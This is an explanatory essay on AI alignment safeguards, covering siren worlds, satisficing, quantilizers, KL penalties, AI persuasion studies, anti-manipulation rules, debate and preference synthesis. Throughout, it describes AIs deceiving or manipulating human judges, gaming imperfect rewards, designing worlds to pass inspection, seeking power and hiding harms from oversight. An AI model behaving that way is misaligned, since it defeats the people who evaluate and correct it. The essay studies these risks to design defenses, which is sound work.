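Arthur has to rely on a learned prediction of Hugh's ratings, which Byrnes regards as one of two unsolved problems he takes from Demski. A person considers several plans every second, and AIs doing enough work to matter would evaluate billions or trillions, so Hugh can't inspect them all. Arthur will act on the prediction even where it differs from the rating Hugh would give. Learned reward models already have this weakness under strong optimization.

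Demski describes a mistake of this kind that more examples would not fix. Suppose people teach an AI what building a bridge means by labeling situations as bridge-building or not. The AI might conclude that the phrase means "what humans labeled as building a bridge." This fits the training examples at least as well as the intended meaning, because the labels define both the examples and the mistaken concept. An approval-directed agent could likewise conclude that Hugh's approval means a high number in the file where he enters his ratings. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a world with a bridge but nobody to label it. People could then tell the two concepts apart, but only if the AI could explain its concepts in terms they understood.

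The other problem is that the substitute is limited to Hugh's knowledge. An AI inventing a new technology might consider a plan that depends on concepts no human has heard of. Hugh would not know whether to approve it, so a faithful model of him would not help. The designers could let the AI rate such plans by its own understanding, but they would then lose the protection of Hugh's judgment where they most needed it.

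A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated person understands. The AI must have built the unfamiliar concept from others, some presumably closer to what people already know, and a concept that can't be explained may be nonsense. Such a reward would help an honest AI make itself clear. But an AI rewarded for explanations that produce a feeling of understanding may learn to produce the feeling without the understanding, as a siren world does.

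### Pride in being honest

Byrnes thinks people show how an intelligent agent might be governed by a judge it has no wish to deceive. He imagines Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires someone, also called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he may be sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as soon as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he finds it unattractive too.

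The imagined Hugh therefore scores plans before Alex acts on them, as the present human does for an approval-directed agent. Byrnes attributes Alex's pride to what he calls Approval Reward, a drive he believes is built into the human brain. If he is right, approval direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence, and an AI with a brain-like design might have a similar drive.

A commenter wondered whether real motives are this simple, since people who deceive someone they admire also risk making an enemy if the truth comes out. Honesty might then be a strategy for keeping allies, and honesty of that kind would give little protection against an AI certain it would never be caught. Byrnes answered a related doubt by saying that some people sometimes stay true to their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise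 them for doing so. A few such cases are enough for his argument, because they show that a brain can work this way.

Alex's restraint also depends on how accurately he imagines Hugh. Byrnes says that Alex's beliefs about Hugh's values are what matter, and those beliefs may be wrong. Someone can even take pride in living up to the standards of a cartoon character. Another commenter pointed out that nothing in the arrangement corrects the imagined approval if it drifts from what is good. An AI could be completely loyal to its idea of Hugh and still act in ways that would horrify the real Hugh. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a way of building safe AI or helps with either of the two unsolved problems.

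## Safeguards that limit the search

Every proposal so far relies on a judge, or an estimate of one, that can err. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong proposes keeping the judge unchanged and searching less, so that the search is unlikely to find the few worlds the judge badly overrates.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a thorough search can turn a small error in an AI's values into the worst outcome. In its example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, diverting one train at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both at 0, because the trains would then crash. The AI gives the first three settings the same ratings but rates the crash at 1, so if it optimizes perfectly, it always crashes the trains.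 Cross and colleagues also prove a result for worlds that vary continuously. For any required level of agreement with human values short of perfect, some set of values meets the requirement and still leads to the worst possible state under unlimited optimization. They don't show that training is likely to produce such values, and they admit that the ones in their proof are unnatural. But they recommend designs that optimize less hard, because better training alone may not be enough.

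### Accepting a world that is good enough

Armstrong first suggests satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. The judge would accept any world that seemed "pretty cool" or "really great," and the designers would choose at random among the accepted worlds. A siren world's extra appeal would then not make it more likely to be chosen than any other acceptable world.

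Another option is to search only a few worlds and take the best. Armstrong thinks that searching a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to find a siren or marketing world, but also very unlikely to find a good one. He guesses that finding good worlds would require searching at least a trillion. Searching more worlds improves the best one found but also raises the risk of finding a siren.

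A commenter suggested stopping at the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than searching a fixed number of worlds. Choosing at random from all the acceptable worlds would require the judge to inspect every one first, and a judge who found one irresistible might then refuse to choose at random. Stopping at the first acceptable world also avoids this problem.

### Counting worlds

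In the comments on his post, Armstrong gave an example in which one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10¹⁰⁵ random worlds would then find about 100,000 acceptable worlds and an expected 10⁻¹⁵ sirens, so even choosing the best-looking world would be safe.

But siren worlds may be much more common than this, because futures run by almost-friendly AIs, whose goals are slightly wrong, can look just like them. If one world in 10¹⁰² is a siren, the same search would turn up about 1,000 of them on average. The best-looking world would then almost certainly be a siren, but a world chosen at random from the roughly 101,000 that pass inspection would be one about 1% of the time.

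| How the world is chosen | Chance of a siren if they are 1 in 10¹²⁰ | Chance if they are 1 in 10¹⁰² |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of 10¹⁰⁵ worlds | 10⁻¹⁵ | Nearly 100% |
| Best-looking of 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ worlds | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | About 5% |
| Random acceptable world, or the first one found | 10⁻²⁰ | About 1% |

A smaller search reduces the danger if the searcher takes the top-ranked world, as Armstrong assumed, because every extra world considered adds to the danger. One commenter doubted that a smaller search helps at all, arguing that the first world to pass inspection has the same chance of being a siren however long the search might have continued. That is correct only if the searcher takes the first acceptable world.

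Raising the standard is also dangerous. If one world in 10¹⁰³ is truly excellent and one in 10¹⁰² is a siren that seems excellent, then sirens make up about 91% of the worlds that pass a test for excellence.

Satisficing is safe only if sirens are rare compared with good worlds that pass the same test, and nobody knows that ratio. Armstrong's figures are illustrative. The ratio also depends on how the searchers draw the worlds. Random arrangements of matter would rarely contain an AI, but realistic futures might often contain one. The commenter who warned about almost-friendly AIs concluded that satisficing would fail. If nine worlds run by almost-friendly AIs passed inspection for every world run by a truly friendly one, a random choice would be bad 90% of the time.

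Limiting the number of worlds considered gives even less protection if an AI designs worlds to suit the judge instead of drawing them at random, because the first one it designs may be a marketing world.

Another commenter compared looking at each new world to pressing a button that pays you but has a one in five million chance of killing you. If a siren would destroy a million units of value and each new world has a one in five million chance of being one, the expected loss from another look is 0.2 units. The search should continue only while the next world is expected to improve on the best so far by more than that. The commenter expected this kind of search, unrestricted but not exhaustive, to do better than a fixed set of choices, and the reply was that it was still a constrained search. Knowing when to stop requires the probability of a siren, which we don't have.

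### Choosing among 25 decisions

Armstrong's last suggestion is to search only the futures that follow from a fixed set of choices. He imagines 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which of 25 AIs to switch on, which stocks to buy or which charities to support. They lead to about 33.6 million (2²⁵) possible futures. A set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world. It is also far more likely to include an acceptable future than 33.6 million random worlds would be, because people picked the decisions for their importance.

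Armstrong adds an "absolutely crucial proviso" that none of the AIs optimizes for passing inspection. If one of them does, half of the futures, about 16.8 million, contain it, and those futures will probably look best.

The proviso is hard to meet because a decision can lead to such an AI indirectly. A commenter imagined that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy stock in a small AI company. If it gets the investment, the company will accidentally build an AI several years later whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI knows it will exist only if the inspectors choose its future, and it can easily make that future attractive to them. In the same comment, which is also the source of the paperclip AI's billboard described earlier, the commenter warned that even the choice of which shoelace to lace first could be lethal if people made it by inspecting detailed predictions. Reducing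 the number of futures doesn't help if each one can contain its own persuader, so the designers would also have to limit what the judge sees.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a more precise kind of satisficing in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer uses a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful engineer, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the best-scoring tenth of what the engineer might do.

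This limits the harm that a mistaken score can cause. Let D(a) be the base's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The top actions have a total probability of q under the base, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. It never takes the other actions. (An action that falls on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is no more than its share.) It follows that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If h(a) is the harm that the score overlooks, and h(a) is never negative, then:

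expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the base. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of its base, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

For example, suppose the engineer has a one in a trillion chance of taking a certain siren action. A maximizer takes it every time, but a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in ten billion chance of taking it, however highly the judge rates it. The proof doesn't depend on why the judge is wrong, so it covers both concealment and seduction.

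A small random search gives a similar guarantee. If someone draws n actions from the base distribution and keeps the best, the chance of keeping any particular action a is at most n × D(a), because the action must first be drawn. Armstrong's search through a thousand worlds therefore makes each siren world at most a thousand times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw.

#### Whom to trust

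The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base is. In the railway example, if the base picks the four states with equal probability, a 0.5-quantilizer picks at random between the two that the AI rates highest, so it crashes the trains half the time. If the base is an experienced signaller who causes a crash once in a million decisions, the same quantilizer causes one at most twice in a million.

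*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. This requires trusting the heap as a whole, though not any particular apple, and the paper raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

Even a base that does little harm on average may not be safe enough. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's analysis to cases where the score can also miss benefits. If the score misses only harms, and the base's expected hidden harm is k, then a q-quantilizer's true value is at least the average score of its actions minus k/q. Suppose the base's average score is 50 and k is 1. If the top 10% of actions average 80, a 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed a value of 70. If the top 1% average 95, a 0.01-quantilizer is guaranteed only −5. The guarantee therefore gets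 worse if q is too small.

The guarantee disappears if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, because they can cancel out in the base but not in the actions the quantilizer selects. If half of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000, the average is zero. But if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only harmful actions. Carey proves that only imitating the base keeps a guarantee in this setting. Decisions about the future of humanity may well fall in this setting, since their hidden consequences could be enormous in either direction.

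Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading scores. One rewarded a car for staying to the right, although its task was to reach a finish line quickly, and an ordinary optimizer parked the car on a hill. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer made it fall over. The third was a pinball game in which the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely, a trick the designer did not want it to use. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the optimizers in all three environments. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only environment where Taylor's guarantee applied. Lack of data may partly explain the pinball result, because Carey had only 380 recordings of the game, and the top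 1% of those is about four games.

Long tasks are another difficulty, because a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each of ten steps separately can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base would. MIRI's summary reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequential decisions and shows that calculating the policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. Training a large model to follow that policy is a separate problem. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs called training a quantilizer an open problem.

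### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Chatbot developers already limit optimization by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behavior. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyze the usual version, in which the model maximizes its reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the base model. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the reward model overrates by 10 points therefore gets about 22,000 times as much weight as it should if λ is 1, and about 7 times as much if λ is 5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows as its errors get larger and as the penalty gets weaker.

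A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer because it limits only the average departure from the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer never makes an action more than 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base is at most log 100, or about 4.6. Another system with the same divergence could take an action with a base probability of one in a trillion about 18% of the time. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, even a tiny divergence can be enough for a system to exploit them.

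Capping the reward restores a firm limit. If rewards run from 0 to B, the ideal penalized model makes no answer more than e^(B/λ) times as likely, which is about 7.4 times if B is 2 and λ is 1. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested caps on a method that steers a chatbot with a reward model as it writes. Without a cap, stronger steering raised the measured reward, but GPT-4 rated the answers as at least as good as unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. With the tightest cap, stronger steering did not harm the answers in this way, although the measured reward was lower.

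Developers can also adjust how hard they search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward too hard must eventually make results worse. It introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best point to stop, and reports that limiting the search this way did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n sampling. Finding that point requires some measure of true quality. Developers can get one for chatbot answers by asking people, but nobody has one for entire futures.

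Limiting the search this way need not waste much of the permitted optimization. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while two common forms of reinforcement learning fell well short.

#### An imitation of a trusted person

These methods all keep an AI close to a base, but the base is usually a model that predicts what people would do, not the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference could be disastrous if the AI is advanced. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but an imperfect imitation presses it 0.5% of the time. An AI that copied the imitation exactly would have a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite one from the person.

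Cohen and colleagues expect good imitations to make such mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor can't rule out everything that people haven't yet had a chance to do, and it should be especially slow to rule out behavior with a simple description, such as "get as much reward as possible." An AI could therefore behave normally until something unprecedented happened and then maximize its reward while keeping the KL divergence small. If describing this change of behavior took 20 extra bits of code, the predictor would have to give an explanation that includes the change at least about one millionth as much weight as one that doesn't, and the KL divergence would be at most about 14 nats.

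More training data would hardly help. It would make unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found that it exploited its base model's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

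A quantilizer has a milder form of this problem. If the imitation assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an action the person would never take, a 0.01-quantilizer may take that action once in 10,000 decisions. Cohen and colleagues propose basing the penalty on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would change the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do." In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version cannot be computed, and they had no way to test an approximation.

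### What a limited search gives up

The limit that makes siren actions unlikely also makes brilliant ones unlikely. If a careful researcher would think of a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that researcher will find it at most once in ten million attempts. If the base contains no action that solves a problem, the quantilizer can't solve it either, because it only chooses from the best 1% of the base's actions.

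Weaker results would put pressure on developers to search harder. A company whose system chose from the top 1% of plans might lose customers to a rival whose system took the best of a billion, and be tempted to reduce q. Each tenfold reduction in q also raises the limit on expected harm tenfold. One developer's restraint doesn't protect anyone from the others. If nine developers each ran a one in 10,000 risk of a catastrophe and a tenth ran a 50% risk, the total risk would still be slightly above 50%.

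A satisficing AI may also build a maximizer, because delegating a task to one is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI's summary argues that quantilizers can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That seems plausible if the base consists of gardeners' plans, but less so if it consists of the plans of AI engineers, whose job is to build optimizers. If one in 200 of an engineer's plans involved building a maximizer, and those plans scored highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose one of them half the time.

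Mild optimization does not by itself stop an AI from seeking power either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes decision rules, including quantilization, that readily pursue different outcomes when someone changes their parameters. If most of the outcomes available to a quantilizer depend on having power, it will often choose to have power. Protection against this has to come from a base distribution that makes seizing power unlikely.

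### Uncertainty about values as an alternative

Armstrong later put less emphasis on limiting the search. A commenter asked whether his more recent work implied that an AI could handle these problems by modeling everything we know about our preferences and our uncertainty about them, including that more of a good thing is usually worth less and less. Siren worlds would then be a warning only against naive optimization. Armstrong largely agreed, but added that "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful."

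An AI that takes account of its uncertainty can reject a siren world even if it searches as hard as it can, because it treats an extraordinary score as a sign that the world may have fooled the judge. Suppose it compares a world that the judge scores at 1,000 with one that the judge scores at 500. It estimates a 10% chance that the first world has fooled the judge and a 0.1% chance that the second has. In either case, a world that has fooled the judge is really worth −10,000. The expected values are −100 and about 490, so the AI chooses the second world without being told to settle for a lower score.

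But a maximizer that relies on these probabilities will favor worlds for which they are too low. If the first world had been designed so well that the AI put the risk at 1% instead of 10%, its expected value would have been 890 and the AI would have chosen it. A search through a few options might never find such a world, which is one reason to limit the search even for an AI that models its uncertainty well.

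## Safeguards that protect the judge

Limiting the search makes a judge less likely to encounter a siren world, but it doesn't make the judge harder to fool if that happens. Designers could also try to make the judge harder to mislead, or stop treating the judge's final verdict as decisive. How much they need these measures depends on how easily an AI can change people's minds.

### How persuasive AI already is

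At the end of 2024, it was still unclear whether language models could be significantly more persuasive than people, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared several AI models with unusually persuasive people. Its four experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

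The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still did better. The figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
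| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

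In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a company that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated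 (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These participants were far from ideal judges. They had 15 minutes, couldn't look things up in the conversation, and had no reason to expect an AI to be trying to persuade them. Some of the results suggest that a better judge would resist more. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a judge who waited before deciding would presumably be less swayed.

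However, the AIs in these experiments were following an instruction to provide information, and nobody searched for the most persuasive possible conversation. The participants also stopped talking to the AIs, whereas the viewer in Armstrong's siren world keeps looking for years. The experiments are most relevant to judges who are ordinary people, such as Hugh or CEV's Last Judge. An all-knowing advisor would recognize every false claim, but these results don't show how hearing many true ones would affect its values.

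### A rule against manipulation

A natural safeguard is to let the AI inform but not manipulate the judge. Armstrong considers the real challenge to be distinguishing legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, and each obvious rule for doing this misses something important.

The simplest rule forbids lying. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, distinguish several accounts of why lying is wrong. Kant thought it was incompatible with the liar's own dignity, while others have held that it deprives the victim of the ability to choose. If the second account is right, a ban on false statements is too narrow, because paltering, which means misleading someone without telling an outright lie, can also deprive people of the ability to choose well. An AI could truthfully tell an inspector that everyone in a future world dies peacefully and leave out that they die at 30.

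Designers could instead forbid the intention to mislead, and try to enforce this by monitoring the AI's reasoning. Jozdien (2023), in *Thoughts on (Solving) Deep Deception*, explains that this may fail because deception depends on what happens in the world, not necessarily on what the model is thinking. If developers reward an AI for summaries that readers find clear, it may learn to leave out complications without ever representing this as deceiving anyone. A siren world that turns up in an innocent search is an extreme case, since nobody intended it to mislead.

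Designers could also apply a test for brainwashing that Carlsmith discusses, which is whether a method of persuasion would work with any content. Testers could have the AI argue for a proposal with one group of people and against it with another. If it moved both groups 13 points toward the side it argued, those shifts would be no evidence of the proposal's merits. If it moved the first group by 13 points and the second by 5, the difference might reflect the better case, but it might also reflect a prejudice that both groups shared. The test requires people the AI has not yet influenced, and it could miss true conclusions that are hard to argue for.

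Finally, designers could allow only influences that the judge accepts in advance, although people could then refuse arguments they need to hear.

A novel that changes someone's mind for what may be good reasons is a hard case for all these rules. Suppose Ruth favors long prison sentences. She reads a novel narrated by a prisoner, cries over it, and a month later supports shorter sentences. The book is fiction, so a ban on lying hardly applies. Its author wanted to change readers' minds, so a ban on intended influence might condemn it. An equally gifted novelist could have moved Ruth the other way with a story about a victim's family, so the book does poorly on the test of arguing both sides. And Ruth might well have refused to read it if someone had told her what it would do. But she says it taught her what a year in prison is like, which sentencing statistics never had, and she is probably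 right.

Now suppose that an AI writes ten thousand novels, predicts Ruth's reaction to each, and gives her the one that will do most to make her favor shorter sentences. It could be word for word the same book, and Ruth's experience of reading it would be identical. But the AI could have found a book to persuade her of almost any conclusion, so her change of mind is much weaker evidence that her new view is correct.

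This suggests a rule that the AI may choose what to show a judge based on accuracy and relevance, but not on the predicted effect on the verdict. Designers have some control over what an AI optimizes, so they may find this rule easier to apply than one that requires them to recognize good changes of mind. However, searching for the world that a judge will rate highest breaks the rule by definition. The rule also prevents an AI from rewriting an accurate summary that it predicts will mislead its reader, though such a rewrite would be useful.

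### Showing the judge less

Designers can also limit how much the AI may tell the judge. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, says that only a finite set of things can be described to us, and a much smaller set can be described without fundamentally changing our values. When a commenter asked for evidence that the second set was much smaller, Armstrong replied by asking whether the commenter could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without their values changing.

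Kaj Sotala, another commenter, replied that a lecture would mainly change instrumental values, which concern the means to other things people want. Armstrong answered that in many areas people have no non-instrumental values until somebody presents them with a problem. They then form lasting values that often depend on how the problem was worded. He mentioned a question about Soviet and American journalists visiting each other's countries. In a survey from the early Cold War, Americans were much more willing to admit Soviet journalists if the interviewer had first asked whether American journalists should be able to work in the Soviet Union.

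A judge might therefore be safer with a short report in a fixed format. If an AI could describe a world only by giving it ten ratings from 1 to 5, it could send about 9.8 million possible reports (5¹⁰), none of which would contain an argument or a story. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with a slower, terser AI provides some evidence that restrictions like this help. But the restrictions in that experiment removed only about 4 of the AI's roughly 14 points of influence, so short messages can still be persuasive.

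A format that limits seduction also makes concealment easier, because the judge can't see whatever the format leaves out. Sotala suggested screening out worlds whose inhabitants suffer by checking for immense amounts of suffering, given a reasonable definition of it. Armstrong replied that this would be hard or impossible in a world that a superintelligence had deliberately obscured. Sotala accepted this but still thought checking for suffering would be easier than working out human values and then checking whether a world satisfies them.

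Sotala contrasted these worlds with one like *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants consider themselves happy but have lost much of their individuality. A measure of suffering would show almost nothing wrong there. He doubted that such a world was a hellworld, because it seemed mildly good to him. People who disagree would want the report to rate individuality too, and others would want it to rate friendship, knowledge or freedom. With each added rating, the designers would come closer to writing the list of values that a judge was meant to replace.

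### Giving the judge a critic

A judge who sees little of a world needs someone to point out what matters. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs take opposite sides of a question before a human judge, with training that rewards whichever one convinces the judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

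Debate could let a judge settle questions about a world too large to inspect. Suppose an AI recommends a future with a million settlements and claims that 5,000 people a year die violently there. Its opponent says the real number is 80,000 and asks for a total for each half of the settlements. If the overall total is too low, the total for at least one half must be too low, so the opponent picks that half and asks again. After 20 rounds a single settlement remains, and the judge can check the claim about it directly.

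Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and on its own it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two AIs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge identified 88.9%.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, results were mixed on whether they did better with a debate than alone.

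Debate also addresses one problem in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where only one side had an AI. If both sides can produce 37 claims in a conversation, neither can win by volume alone. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* mentions that AI-generated content on the two sides of an issue might cancel out. But debate works only if the truth keeps an advantage after this cancellation. It probably does when a debater can prove a claim by quoting the story. The advantage is less clear when the question is whether a strange new way of life is good, and in such cases the more seductive debater may win.

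A dishonest debater may also win by making an argument too long to check, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. The honest side may know that the conclusion is false, but neither side can find the error in the argument. Debate works in the example of the violent deaths because every false total can be traced to one settlement.

#### Whether a critic can always explain what is wrong

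A critic can help only if it can tell the judge what is wrong. Armstrong examines whether it always can, using hellworlds, worlds of very low value by our standards. It seems that some must be indescribable. A powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could make its terrible parts too complex for anyone to describe to us, and we have no reason to think that all indescribable worlds are good.

Armstrong then argues that a trustworthy AI, one that always speaks in ways that increase our understanding, could at least summarize what is wrong with a hellworld. A hellworld goes against our values, and those values come from us through some procedure, whether by finding what stays constant in them, combining the contradictory ones or extrapolating them. The AI could name a value that the world violates and say which part of the procedure produced it. If nobody could ever summarize the violation, even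 in this indirect way, it is hard to see how the world could violate our values at all, and Armstrong calls such a case "almost definitionally impossible."

A commenter compared indescribable hellworlds to the true statements that a formal system cannot prove, according to Gödel's theorem. Armstrong replied that this was what he feared, and that he was trying to find out whether the concept made sense.

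The comparison shows a gap in his argument. A theorem may follow from a page of axioms even if its shortest proof is too long for anyone to read. Likewise, our values may come from us through so many steps that we could not follow the explanation. The critic could then say only that the world violates a value people would adopt after a million years of reflection. This is a summary in Armstrong's sense, but the judge could not check it, and the opposing AI would deny it. A summary is enough for a judge who trusts the AI, but debate is meant to work without that trust.

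Armstrong concludes that trustworthy debate is "FAI complete," meaning that anyone who could build AIs trustworthy enough for it would probably already know how to build a friendly AI. He is very skeptical that we can get such AIs. A defender of debate could answer that neither AI needs to be honest by nature, as long as honesty is the winning strategy.

### Using more than the final verdict

All the safeguards so far keep the judge's approval as the final test of a plan. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *How to solve deception and still fail*, argues that an AI that deceives nobody may still produce approved plans that are bad. King Midas endorsed a plan to turn everything he touched into gold, and he really did want more gold, but he failed to think about food. Steiner points out that approval is only one kind of evidence about what people value, along with the preferences implied by their behavior,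 signs in the brain that they like something, the results of healthy self-reflection, the views of their community and what they will approve of later. The way an AI selects plans may lead it to ones that people approve of now but that all the other evidence counts against.

Designers could judge plans by several kinds of evidence, so that approval alone isn't enough. But if an AI searches for the plan that scores best on all the evidence together, the added kinds become part of the inspection criteria. Evidence from before the AI starts to influence anyone is more useful, because the AI can't have shaped it.

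Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (June 2019) relies mainly on such evidence. It proposes to build a utility function for a person out of partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mind between situations that differ in only a few respects. For example, Mira may imagine a friend lying to her about her singing and prefer to hear the truth. She isn't comparing entire universes, only two versions of one conversation. An AI would have to identify many such comparisons, extend them to situations she has never imagined, and put them on a common scale. In simplified form, the result for a world w is:

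U(w) = Σ cᵢpᵢ(w),

where pᵢ(w) says how well the world satisfies her i-th preference, and cᵢ is the weight of that preference. Preferences about preferences help to determine the weights. If Mira enjoys gossip but wishes she didn't, her enjoyment gets less weight.

This approach allows a person's preferences to conflict. Mira also wants to spare her friends' feelings, which sometimes conflicts with her belief in honesty. If she kept reflecting until the conflict disappeared, she might stop caring about honesty. The synthesis keeps both preferences and weighs them against each other. It also doesn't depend on showing her the resulting world and asking whether she loves it, so a siren world's irresistible appearance gives it no advantage.

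But the designers have to make many of the choices they had hoped to leave to the judge. They can't tell from Mira's behavior which of her choices express preferences and which are mistakes. Two reasonable ways of weighting her preferences may lead the AI to choose very different futures. And because she formed her preferences in ordinary situations, an AI that extends them to extraordinary ones may get them badly wrong. Weaker optimization would therefore still be a sensible precaution.

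#### People who distrust their later approval

A person can also use preferences about their preferences to guard against their own future judgment. Suppose Mira is asked about moving permanently into a simulated world and says, "If I come to approve of this, assume I was manipulated." An AI that followed her latest verdict would ignore this instruction as soon as she changed her mind, which is when she wanted it to apply.

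A synthesized utility function could honor her instruction. Suppose her present preference against moving into the simulation counts for −10 and, after a year of conversations with a very persuasive AI, she develops a preference for moving that counts for +30. If both had full weight, the total would be +20 and the AI would move her. Her instruction sets the weight of the new preference to zero, so the total remains −10 and she stays where she is. She could also ask for the later approval to be discounted rather than ignored. Any weight below one third would still keep her out of the simulation, because 30 × ⅓ = 10, but the new preference could then tip the balance if other considerations also favored moving.

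The instruction is harmful when the later approval comes from real moral learning. Suppose a father, Tomas, believes he should choose his daughters' husbands, and says that if he ever approves of letting them choose, somebody must have corrupted him. Over the next ten years he listens to his daughters, sees how unhappy one of them is in the marriage he arranged, and changes his mind. An AI that honored his instruction would keep treating his old view as his real one, and might go on helping to arrange marriages he now opposes.

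How much this matters depends on the stakes. Let m be the probability that a later approval results from manipulation, L the loss from acting on a manipulated approval, and G the loss from ignoring a genuine one. Ignoring the approval is better on average if:

m × L > (1 − m) × G.

If L is 100 and G is 20, this holds whenever m is more than one in six. A permanent move into a simulation might have stakes like these, since Mira could move later but might never be able to return. In Tomas's case, the larger loss may come from ignoring what he has learned, and his daughters would bear much of it. A utility function for him alone would count their loss only to the extent that he cares about them.

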